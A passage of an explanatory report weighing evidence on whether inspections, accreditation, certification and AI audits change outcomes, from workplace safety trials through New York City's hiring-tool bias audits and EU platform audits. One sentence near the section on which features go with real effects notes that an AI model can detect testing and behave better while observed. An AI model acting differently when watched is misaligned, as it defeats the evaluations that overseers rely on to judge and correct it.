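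Levine imagines 100 firms with average injury rates that adopt the programme's methods, which in this example do nothing. Two years later, some firms have fewer injuries by luck and others have more. Only the firms with fewer injuries can join the programme. Its members then have low injury rates that have fallen since they adopted the methods, so a useless programme appears to work. An AI certificate that a vendor can get only after passing a test would mislead researchers in the same way if they left out the vendors that tried and failed.

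Selection can also make a useful inspection look harmful. Inspectors often visit workplaces that have had accidents or complaints, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others. Comparing injury rates before and after a visit doesn't solve this, because they usually fall after a spike whether or not an inspector comes. Similarly, an AI company that commissions an audit after an unusually bad month will probably do better the next month, even if it ignores the report.

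Inspections can also change how many incidents get recorded. In the late 1980s OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. Levine attributes the rise to better records. An AI developer that starts logging incidents properly on an auditor's advice will likewise appear to have become less safe.

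Some firms improve only while they are being audited, and others move a problem to where the auditor isn't looking. For example, the hiring vendor could equalise interview rates by inviting more women to interview for the lowest-paid jobs. A frontier developer could run a risky experiment on an internal model that the audit doesn't cover. To detect this, researchers need measurements from outside the audit's dates and scope.

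### Random inspections of workplaces

If firms are chosen for inspection at random, the inspected and uninspected groups should be alike on average in every other way. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Science*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 uninspected ones from the same industries and regions, choosing the firm closest in size when there were several candidates.

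Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 18%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%. Levine and colleagues found no evidence that inspections reduced employment, sales, credit ratings or the firms' chances of survival. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims to avoid the record-keeping problem, because firms had no new reason to record those claims differently after an inspection. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period they studied.

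The inspectors worked for the government, so the result is evidence for public enforcement and only indirectly for private audits. The comparison also wasn't fully random, because the researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn the firms and had to build a comparison group themselves. A US Department of Labor review therefore rated the causal evidence as moderate, although it noted that injury trends in the two groups had been similar before the inspections. But the study could have missed some of the benefit, because the threat of a visit may also make uninspected firms safer.

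Random selection of workplaces for inspection later allowed a stricter test. From 2001 to 2010, many OSHA offices could not visit every workplace on their high-injury lists, so software picked at random which ones to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, covers 13,251 workplaces. Over the year of the inspection and the next three, those picked had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than those not picked. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. Arnold Ventures calls the result "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence".

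The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. This figure covers a longer period and measures the effect of being inspected, not of being picked for inspection. The two effects differ because the lottery didn't fully control who got inspected. An appendix by Johnson and colleagues shows that four years later, inspectors had visited 78% of the workplaces the lottery picked and 28% of those it didn't. The lottery had therefore changed the inspection status of only about half the workplaces. If being picked reduces injuries by 3%, a crude estimate for an actual inspection is 3% divided by 0.5, or 6%. A trial of AI audits would need a similar correction if some developers in the group not assigned audits hired auditors anyway.

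Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections*, pooled results from Europe and North America and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces (confidence interval 3% to 43%). Most of the studies did not assign inspections at random, so selection may explain some of the difference between this result and the smaller American estimates. The reviewers also wanted to include inspections by accident insurers, which are closer to private AI audits, but data protection rules prevented them from getting any of the reports they requested.

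### Accredited hospitals and the week of the visit

Hospital accreditation resembles most AI audits more closely, because hospitals choose and pay a private accreditor. To receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, an American hospital needs either private accreditation or a review by a state agency. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that states reviewed, using 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 or over.

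| Measure | Accredited | State-reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant. Lam and colleagues conclude that accreditation "is not associated with lower mortality", but the data are less conclusive than this wording suggests. The gap in medical deaths was 0.4 percentage points, or four deaths per 1,000 patients, and it fell short of significance because the researchers had set a strict threshold to allow for four comparisons.

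The hospitals also differed before anyone assessed them. Of the state-reviewed hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds and 62% were rural, compared with 36% and 11% of the accredited ones. Lam and colleagues adjusted for these differences and for patients' illnesses, but not for things they had no data on, such as how well managers ran each hospital. They expected richer hospitals to seek accreditation, which should have made accreditation look better than it was.

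Both groups had an outside check, so the study compares private with public assurance. PSNet's *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, a summary from a US health agency, suggests that the two kinds of review may have become alike in their methods and effectiveness. If so, similar results could mean that both work or that neither does. A comparison of AI firms with two different certificates would have the same limitation.

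In a column for the American College of Surgeons, Pellegrini (2019) objects that studies should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. He cites a count of 170 published articles in which 79% favoured accreditation or certification and 2% went against it. His objection is fair, but the count gives a small, weak study as much weight as a large one, and favourable results are easier to publish. Lam and colleagues also point out that much of the earlier research measured procedures emphasised by the Joint Commission, the main accreditor. A hospital can improve its score on these procedures without its patients living longer.

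The Joint Commission's visits are unannounced, which allows a different comparison. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during the week of a visit with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. The data covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, with about 245,000 admissions in the weeks of visits and 1.46 million in the other weeks. Since the hospitals did not know the date, they could not easily postpone risky cases, and the two groups of patients were similar.

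Within 30 days, 7.03% of patients admitted during a visit died, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 830 admissions during a visit. In major teaching hospitals it was 0.38 points. Barnett and colleagues shuffled the visit dates at random 1,000 times, and the real difference was larger than 99.5% of the differences from shuffled dates. They could not identify what staff had done differently, because infections and other safety measures did not change significantly.

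The effect did not last, so patients who arrived in other weeks did not benefit. The Joint Commission visits a hospital every 18 to 36 months. Even at the shortest interval, if the death rate falls by 0.12 points for one week in 78, the hospital's overall death rate falls by less than 0.002 points. Extra vigilance can therefore save lives, but the change in the yearly figures is far too small for a study like Lam's to detect.

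### A privacy seal that attracted worse websites

In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) found that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. A lax certificate attracts the least trustworthy sellers, which economists call *adverse selection*.

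The counts are in a conference version, *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), which covers about half a million popular websites. Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on test computers and checked them for spyware.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
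|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site slightly less. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity and looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

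TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' own statements and reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything. The rival seal, BBBOnLine, required a more detailed check and membership in a local business bureau. Its members did slightly better than average, but with only three bad sites, the difference could be due to chance. The stricter process was slow, and BBBOnLine eventually closed the privacy seal to new applicants.

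TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website. Both sets of figures could be right, because TRUSTe described changes at the sites, near the middle of the causal chain, while Edelman measured what happened to visitors. Bad sites could have improved a little to get the seal and still have been worse than average. The comparison therefore cannot establish whether certification made any site better or worse.

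Edelman also had a potential conflict of interest, since he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not cover. For example, a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking those rules. But visitors who saw the seal probably thought it meant the business was decent in general.

### ISO 14001 and certificates held for show

ISO 14001 is an environmental standard that works much like ISO/IEC 42001, in that it requires a management system but sets no limit on emissions. More than 300,000 organisations were certified by 2014. Most published studies report that certified firms improve, but many use similar methods in the same few countries, and their findings on environmental performance are unstable.

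Part of the reason is that firms with the same certificate do very different amounts of work. Some want it mainly to satisfy customers and then put little time or money into maintaining the system. Their environmental performance does not differ significantly from that of uncertified firms. Performance depends on how thoroughly a site follows the standard, and a study that records only whether a site is certified does not measure that.

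If six in ten certified firms do nothing and the rest cut emissions by 10%, the average cut is 4%. A researcher would then need about six times as many firms to detect the effect than if every firm had cut emissions by 10%, because the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect (10/4 squared is 6.25). A better study would measure how much each firm uses its management system. For ISO/IEC 42001, a researcher could count how often a risk assessment delayed or changed a release. A company that has held the certificate for three years without such a case may be very careful, or it may be documenting risk assessments that don't affect its decisions.

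### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies five basic controls, including firewalls and software updates, against common online attacks. An outside certifier reviews the organisation's answers to a questionnaire, and the higher tier, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent technical tests. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the government, surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one.

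Among certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 91% felt that the scheme had made them more confident that they could withstand an attack. But organisations without the certificate were similarly confident about their own security. Pye Tait Consulting suspects that many of these organisations overestimated their security, and confidence is poor evidence of safety. Certificate holders also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the scheme, and if so, certification changed less than its supporters suppose.

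Many of the certificate holders received the survey through the firms that had certified them, so the sample was not random. The consultants did not try to measure how much the controls reduced successful attacks, because attacks are rare at any one organisation and victims may not report them. Of those asked whether using the scheme to manage suppliers had led to fewer incidents, 8% said yes and 57% said it was too difficult to tell.

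There is stronger evidence that the controls work when organisations apply them. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues in which the controls dealt with 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. Without the controls, none were dealt with. This is evidence about outputs, and it doesn't show how many organisations adopted the controls because of the certificate. The survey suggests that a broader security certificate is no substitute for Cyber Essentials. Of 53 organisations certified to ISO 27001, a management standard for information security, but not to Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five controls.

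The UK government relies on insurance data for its main claim about the outcomes of Cyber Essentials. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, a minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim and that this "can now prove" the scheme drives better security. Pye Tait Consulting reports an earlier figure of 80% fewer claims, for organisations with the same policy.

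A lower claim rate among certified organisations doesn't prove that certification reduces claims, because careful organisations may be more likely to get certified. Suppose 1% of 1,000 careful organisations and 10% of 1,000 careless ones make a claim each year. If 900 of the careful ones and 50 of the careless ones get a certificate that has no effect, the certified group makes 14 claims among 950 members, and the uncertified group makes 96 among 1,050. The certified group's claim rate is 84% lower, entirely because of who chose to apply.

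The selection in this example is extreme, and the true effect of Cyber Essentials is probably not zero. Insurers could estimate it by comparing how organisations' claims changed after certification with how claims changed at similar uncertified organisations over the same years. A better test would offer free certification to a random half of several thousand small firms. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that fewer than 1% of the more than five million eligible organisations hold a certificate, so there are plenty of uncertified firms to recruit.

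### How many systems a trial of AI audits would need

Suppose 10% of AI systems of some kind cause a serious incident each year, and an audit would cut this to 5%. A regulator wants to test the audit by assigning it at random. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing an effect when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% *power*. The number of systems needed in each group is

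n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.10, p₂ is 0.05 and p̄ is their average, 0.075. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% power. The first term in the brackets is about 0.730 and the second about 0.312. The square of their sum is 1.086, and dividing by 0.05² gives about 435. The regulator therefore needs to watch 435 audited systems and 435 unaudited ones for a year.

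Halving serious incidents would be a large effect. If audits cut them by only 9%, about the effect found in the workplace studies, the regulator would need roughly 16,700 systems in each group. Levine and colleagues managed with 409 firms in each group because they followed the firms for years and counted many injuries, including minor ones.

A trial with 870 employers might be feasible for hiring tools, but a trial of that size is not feasible for frontier developers. With five audited and five unaudited developers, and the incident rates assumed for the employer trial, there is a 46% chance that neither group has a serious incident in a given year. Collecting 435 developer-years in each group would take 87 years. Counting every customer's copy of a model as a separate system would not help much, because copies share the same faults.

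Researchers can learn much more by measuring events that are more frequent than serious incidents. To detect a fall in a safeguard's failure rate from 2% to 1%, for example, an assessor needs about 2,300 independent requests before the audit and the same number after it. Software can send these in a day. The failure rate is still only an output, though, and a fall doesn't show that the audit caused it.

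An assessor can also trace what each finding led to. Before the audit, the developer could give an outsider its list of known faults and its release plan. If the assessor then finds a fault that isn't on the list, the developer delays the release, and a retest confirms the repair, the audit very probably caused the change. If the fault was already on the list with a date for fixing it, the audit may have added nothing. This method works even with one developer, but it can't be used to determine what would have happened to users if the fault had remained.

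Time series are another option when there are few organisations. A South Korean study, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*, found that fewer heart attack and stroke patients died after their hospitals gained accreditation than before, but treatment could have been improving everywhere. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* had a stronger design because it compared trends before and after accreditation with those in a control group. It found no significant improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety, and deaths in hospital rose for reasons the researchers could not explain. An AI regulator could track monthly failure rates in the same way, with a similar unaudited product as the control.

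A large developer with 40 internal monitoring systems could run its own small experiment by picking 20 at random for audit in the first half of the year and testing all 40 in July. The comparison would underestimate the benefit if engineers applied lessons from the audited 20 to the rest. The developer could also plant known faults to test the assessor. If she finds 12 of 20, she probably catches between 36% and 81% of faults like those. To see whether improvements last, someone should repeat the tests on an unannounced date and include a few behaviours just outside the audit's scope.

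### Which features go with real effects

The strongest evidence of improvement comes from California's inspections, the federal lottery and the pollution audits in Gujarat. In all three, the firm did not choose who checked it, and a public authority could punish violations. TRUSTe depended on fees from the sites it certified and hardly ever withdrew a seal. None of these studies can separate the effect of independence from the effect of penalties, because the successful schemes had both. None of them randomly assigned voluntary private certificates, so the evidence for them comes from weaker comparisons.

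Earlier reviews cited by Schubert and colleagues attribute the effect of inspections mainly to the fear of sanctions. They also suggest that inspections focused on specific hazards work better than general ones, and that the first visit improves compliance the most. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have been nearly as effective, and is easier to copy. AI auditors could similarly start with the systems that already cause the most complaints.

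AI audits are less promising than factory inspections in some ways. An inspector knows what a missing machine guard looks like, and a new guard may protect workers for years. AI auditors have fewer settled standards, and a developer may replace the model within months. Injured workers also know they are hurt and can claim compensation, and Levine and colleagues used those claims as data. Applicants whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects usually never find out, so researchers may lack the records of harm they would need to tell whether an audit reduced it.

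A model can also detect that it is being tested, so both the system and the staff may behave better under observation. But software is easier to observe than a hospital ward, and a developer can monitor a deployed system every day. If someone acts on the results, the extra care taken during an inspection week could last all year.

A finding from an AI audit could also protect more people than one from a factory inspection. A safety inspector who gets a factory to fix a machine protects the people who work there. If an auditor gets a developer to fix a fault in a hiring model that a thousand employers use, the next update can protect job applicants at all of them. A bad repair can also reach all of them at once, so retesting the model matters more than retesting the machine.

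## What legally required audits of AI systems have changed

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Its Local Law 144 has applied to hiring tools since July 2023, and researchers have checked who complied, what the audits contained and how the city enforced the law. The European Union's yearly audits of large online platforms and an American settlement with Meta over housing adverts work differently. Comparing the three gives some idea of which legal requirements lead companies to change.

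### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers *automated employment decision tools*, which employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer that uses one must:

- hire an independent auditor to test the tool for bias every year
- post a summary of the latest audit on its website
- tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool, and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses

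The auditor mainly calculates *impact ratios*, which divide each group's selection rate by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. If the tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for all candidates. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not by age or disability.

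American enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of *adverse impact*, which means a practice disadvantages one group, whatever the employer intended. This four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Under city guidance, employers need not act on an audit's outcome, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although it might be sued under other laws.

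The law relies on publicity instead. Its supporters expected job seekers to avoid employers that used biased tools, employers to demand fairer tools, and vendors to compete on fairness. This can work only if employers publish audits and job seekers can find and understand them.

Many tools fall outside the law. It covers a tool only if the output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other criterion, or overrides a conclusion reached another way. Suppose two hospital groups in New York buy the same hiring tool. One ranks applicants mainly by the tool's score, while the other says its recruiters give the score and the CV equal weight. Only the first needs an audit, and no outsider can easily check what the second group's recruiters do. The law also makes the employer responsible for the audit, although the vendor usually built the tool and holds the data. The city chose this arrangement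 mainly because it has no jurisdiction over vendors based elsewhere.

### How a correct ratio can hide bias

Auditors may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. This *pooling* gives a small employer enough data for a meaningful calculation, but it can also hide what that employer's applicants experience. In this example, each employer receives equal numbers of applications from women and men:

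| | Women selected | Men selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 520 of 1,100 (47.3%) | 540 of 1,100 (49.1%) | 0.96 |

Employer B can post the pooled audit, with its ratio of 0.96, even though women who apply there are half as likely to be selected as men. At these selection rates, the pooled ratio would fall below 0.8 only if B had more than 833 applicants of each sex. B's applicants would learn nothing useful from the audit, even though every figure in it would be correct.

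*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that readers often could not tell how much of the data in an employer's audit was the employer's own. The researchers, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, and three universities, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue. The analyses may have used pooled data from several employers, but the reports did not make this clear.

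The use of the median in the law's formula for scoring tools is another problem, because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median. The formula gives an impact ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews the 200 highest scorers, and they are 140 men and 60 women, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.43, which the formula doesn't capture.

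Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The rule is meant to avoid unreliable results from small samples, but its cutoff is a percentage rather than a number of people. If an employer receives 100,000 applications, an auditor could omit a group of 1,900 people, which is large enough to estimate a selection rate to within about two percentage points. In practice, the omissions mostly affect Indigenous applicants.

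### How few employers posted an audit

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that the search and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

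These numbers don't prove that any particular employer broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might also have commissioned an audit and kept the result private, or posted it where the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty *null compliance*. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they can't calculate the compliance rate because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

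The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits that the students had missed. Trained searchers can miss an audit in half an hour of searching, so few applicants will come across one. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent those that hire warehouse or restaurant staff.

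The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports with 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. Auditors in a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would break the four-fifths (0.8) rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although they couldn't establish why.

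Selective publication can make audit results look much better than they are. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get a bad result. If 60% of those with good results publish them, but only 10% of those with bad results do, readers will see 30 good results and five bad ones. About 14% of the published audits will show a problem, compared with 50% of all the audits.

An employer with a bad result may have a financial reason to hide it. The fine for ignoring the law is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If the employer thinks it has a 2% chance of paying that, the expected cost of silence is about $11,000. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 could give evidence to a federal agency or to rejected applicants who want to sue, and a lawsuit could easily cost more. A law that required publication and gave some credit for prompt repairs would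 change this calculation.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues found 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Almost all of the 500 use software to manage job applications, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found such ratios to be rare, and both findings can be right because each report contains many ratios, about 30 in each of the 13 reports in the earlier study. If 2.3% of ratios are below 0.8 and low ratios occur independently, a report with 30 ratios has about a 50% chance of containing at least one. This calculation is rough because low ratios probably cluster in certain tools. Even so, one low ratio among dozens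 is weak evidence of bias, particularly when it comes from a small group.

All the ratios below 0.8 came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a ratio below 0.8, a group of non-White applicants had a rate less than four-fifths of the rate for a group of White applicants. The remaining sets had no such clear pattern.

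Missing information is a more serious weakness. Applicants often decline to state their sex or race, and 83% of the audits lacked these details for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could affect a group's selection rate. If *a* applicants are known to belong to the group, *s* of them were selected, and another *x* applicants are of unknown background, its true rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*).

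Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, giving a reported ratio of 0.8, while another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 27% (40 of 150) and the ratio would be 0.53. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, the women's rate would be 60%, above the men's 50%. On these extreme assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, 28% of the ratios were below 0.8.

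Some audits contained no information about real applicants. The law allows made-up "test data" when there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports used it. Sometimes the auditor had produced the candidates' scores with a random number generator. These scores will show little or no bias whatever the tool does, because the tool didn't produce them.

It is also hard to tell from the audits whether tools improved. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a counterpart from 2024. Several employers or auditors had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, and many reports did not identify the version of the tool. If a ratio rose from 0.7 to 0.85, readers couldn't tell whether the vendor had repaired the tool, the employer had changed its cut-off or the auditor had used different data.

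Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to a public register in a standard format and keep old audits available. The ACLU campaigns on discrimination in hiring and has an interest in showing that the law is weak, but the team published its data and code, so others can check the work.

### What auditors met in practice

*Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, explains some of these defects using interviews with 16 people who audited hiring tools or helped clients prepare for audits. Most liked the law's aim but did not think it worked well. One considered it a bad first attempt that had to come before better ones.

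Getting data was a major obstacle. The employer hires the auditor, but the vendor often holds the records, and the law doesn't require it to release them. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with vendors. Some clients were bound by confidentiality agreements with their vendors, and others didn't collect data on sex or ethnicity and took this to mean that their tools could not be biased. The rules prohibit auditors from guessing applicants' backgrounds, but some auditors did so anyway, using applicants' names. One client with no data on sex assumed an even split because the national population is about half female.

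An auditor pointed out how easy it would be to cheat by picking the rows of a dataset that gave "stellar results". The interviewees said they would never do this, but the city's guidance gave them so much freedom that a reader couldn't have detected it if they had.

The interviewees also disagreed about what independence means. The law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the vendor but has few rules about other ties. Some interviewees sold advice along with the audit, while others thought an auditor should never advise. Many of them audited companies they already worked with. According to the interviews, the auditor in some early audits was another department of the employer, which would fail most of the criteria proposed for an independent assessor.

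The law did change some things inside companies. Auditors said it gave their clients a reason to write down what their AI systems did, and gave staff who had not been involved before a say in how their company used AI. One client, told that its tool had a problem, first denied it, then despaired, and finally accepted it. These accounts come from people who earn a living from audits and cover only clients who agreed to one, but they describe real decisions that the published reports leave out.

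### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mostly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, but it received only two about hiring tools from July 2023 to June 2025 (Hoodline, 2026). New York's State Comptroller audited the department's work over that period and, in December 2025, called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

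Two complaints in a city of eight million people are weak evidence that the tools cause little harm, because applicants rarely know that a tool rejected them, and those who do know may struggle to report it. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone helpline by posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer they were accusing.

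The department had also reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. Nobody has ruled on these, but the gap suggests that the department's reviews were not thorough. The department had made little use of its workbook for such reviews or of technical experts elsewhere in the city government.

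The choice of companies was arguably a bigger weakness than the quality of the review. All 32 came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the ACLU. These employers had at least tried to comply, so even a perfect review could not have found one that ignored the law. The Comptroller concluded that the department had the power to investigate on its own initiative but rarely used it, whereas Wright and colleagues thought it had no such power.

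The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better, review audits more thoroughly and monitor whether employers renew them each year. It declined to research why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that doesn't depend on complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits, so they have a commercial reason to tell employers to expect stricter enforcement.

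In May 2026, Councilmember Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office within the department, which would run an online complaint portal and recommend enforcement action. Harmalkar's *CM Won Introduces AI Oversight Bill* describes the bill as a result of the Comptroller's audit. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees, including their hiring. The study could produce useful evidence, but it won't cover private employers.

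By November the department had a larger budget, more staff, a new data analysis division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive federal enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The firm includes algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities, alongside hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions. If the department brings cases under Local Law 144, employers may reconsider whether it is cheaper to stay silent.

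### Whether hiring became fairer

Wright and colleagues conclude that the law's design makes it impossible to know whether it has reduced discrimination. Researchers can't track impact ratios over time without a register, and the employers that publish are a self-selected group. Most of the evidence covers only whether an audit took place, not whether it led to a better outcome.

New York City's law does seem to have discouraged some employers from using AI hiring tools. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. One employer that replied to Wright and colleagues said it still used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

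Applicants may or may not benefit when an employer drops a tool. Suppose the tool selected women at 0.7 times the rate of men. If the employer's recruiters select women at 0.9 times the rate of men, women are better off without the tool. If the recruiters' ratio is 0.6, women are worse off, and nobody will find out because the law doesn't require audits of human decisions. Wright and colleagues therefore suggest that employers should also have to report on whatever they use in place of the tool.

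Large American employers already report the sex and race of their staff to the federal government. Researchers with access to those records could run a better study by comparing the same companies' offices inside and outside the city, before and after July 2023. The comparison would include employers that published nothing, which would avoid selective publication. A small effect would still be hard to detect, because many employers in the city don't use these tools and few of those that do changed their practices.

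### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing the risks its service poses to society and explaining how its *recommender system*, the software that chooses what each user sees, ranks content. *Auditing Work* notes that these audits may use methods similar to those of New York City's audits. Management consultancies were selling the EU audits in 2023 but had stayed out of the New York market.

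The platform chooses its auditor, but the Act limits ties between the two more strictly than New York does. The auditor can't provide related non-audit services to the platform in the year before the audit or the year after it. It can audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. An auditor in New York has no comparable right to a vendor's records.

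Each audit ends in an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to report what it has done about each recommendation, or to justify refusing it and describe an alternative. It must publish both reports but may remove confidential information. The European Commission receives the full versions and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

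Unlike Local Law 144, these rules require a response to audit findings. They also give researchers a dated public record of each recommendation and the platform's reply. But the audits assess compliance, and many of the duties have no numerical threshold. Large platforms have to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on *profiling*, or inferences about the individual user. An auditor can easily check that this option exists and works, but would find it much harder to judge whether a platform properly assessed the risk that its recommendations harm teenagers' mental health. As with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a positive audit opinion may show only that the platform followed a documented process.

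It can also be hard to tell whether an audit caused a change, because the Commission investigates the same companies. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case over fears that a TikTok scheme that rewarded users for watching videos was addictive. In August TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU. The first audit reports appeared that November, so they can't have caused the withdrawal. For later changes, researchers would need to check whether the auditor raised the problem before the Commission did.

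### Meta's housing adverts

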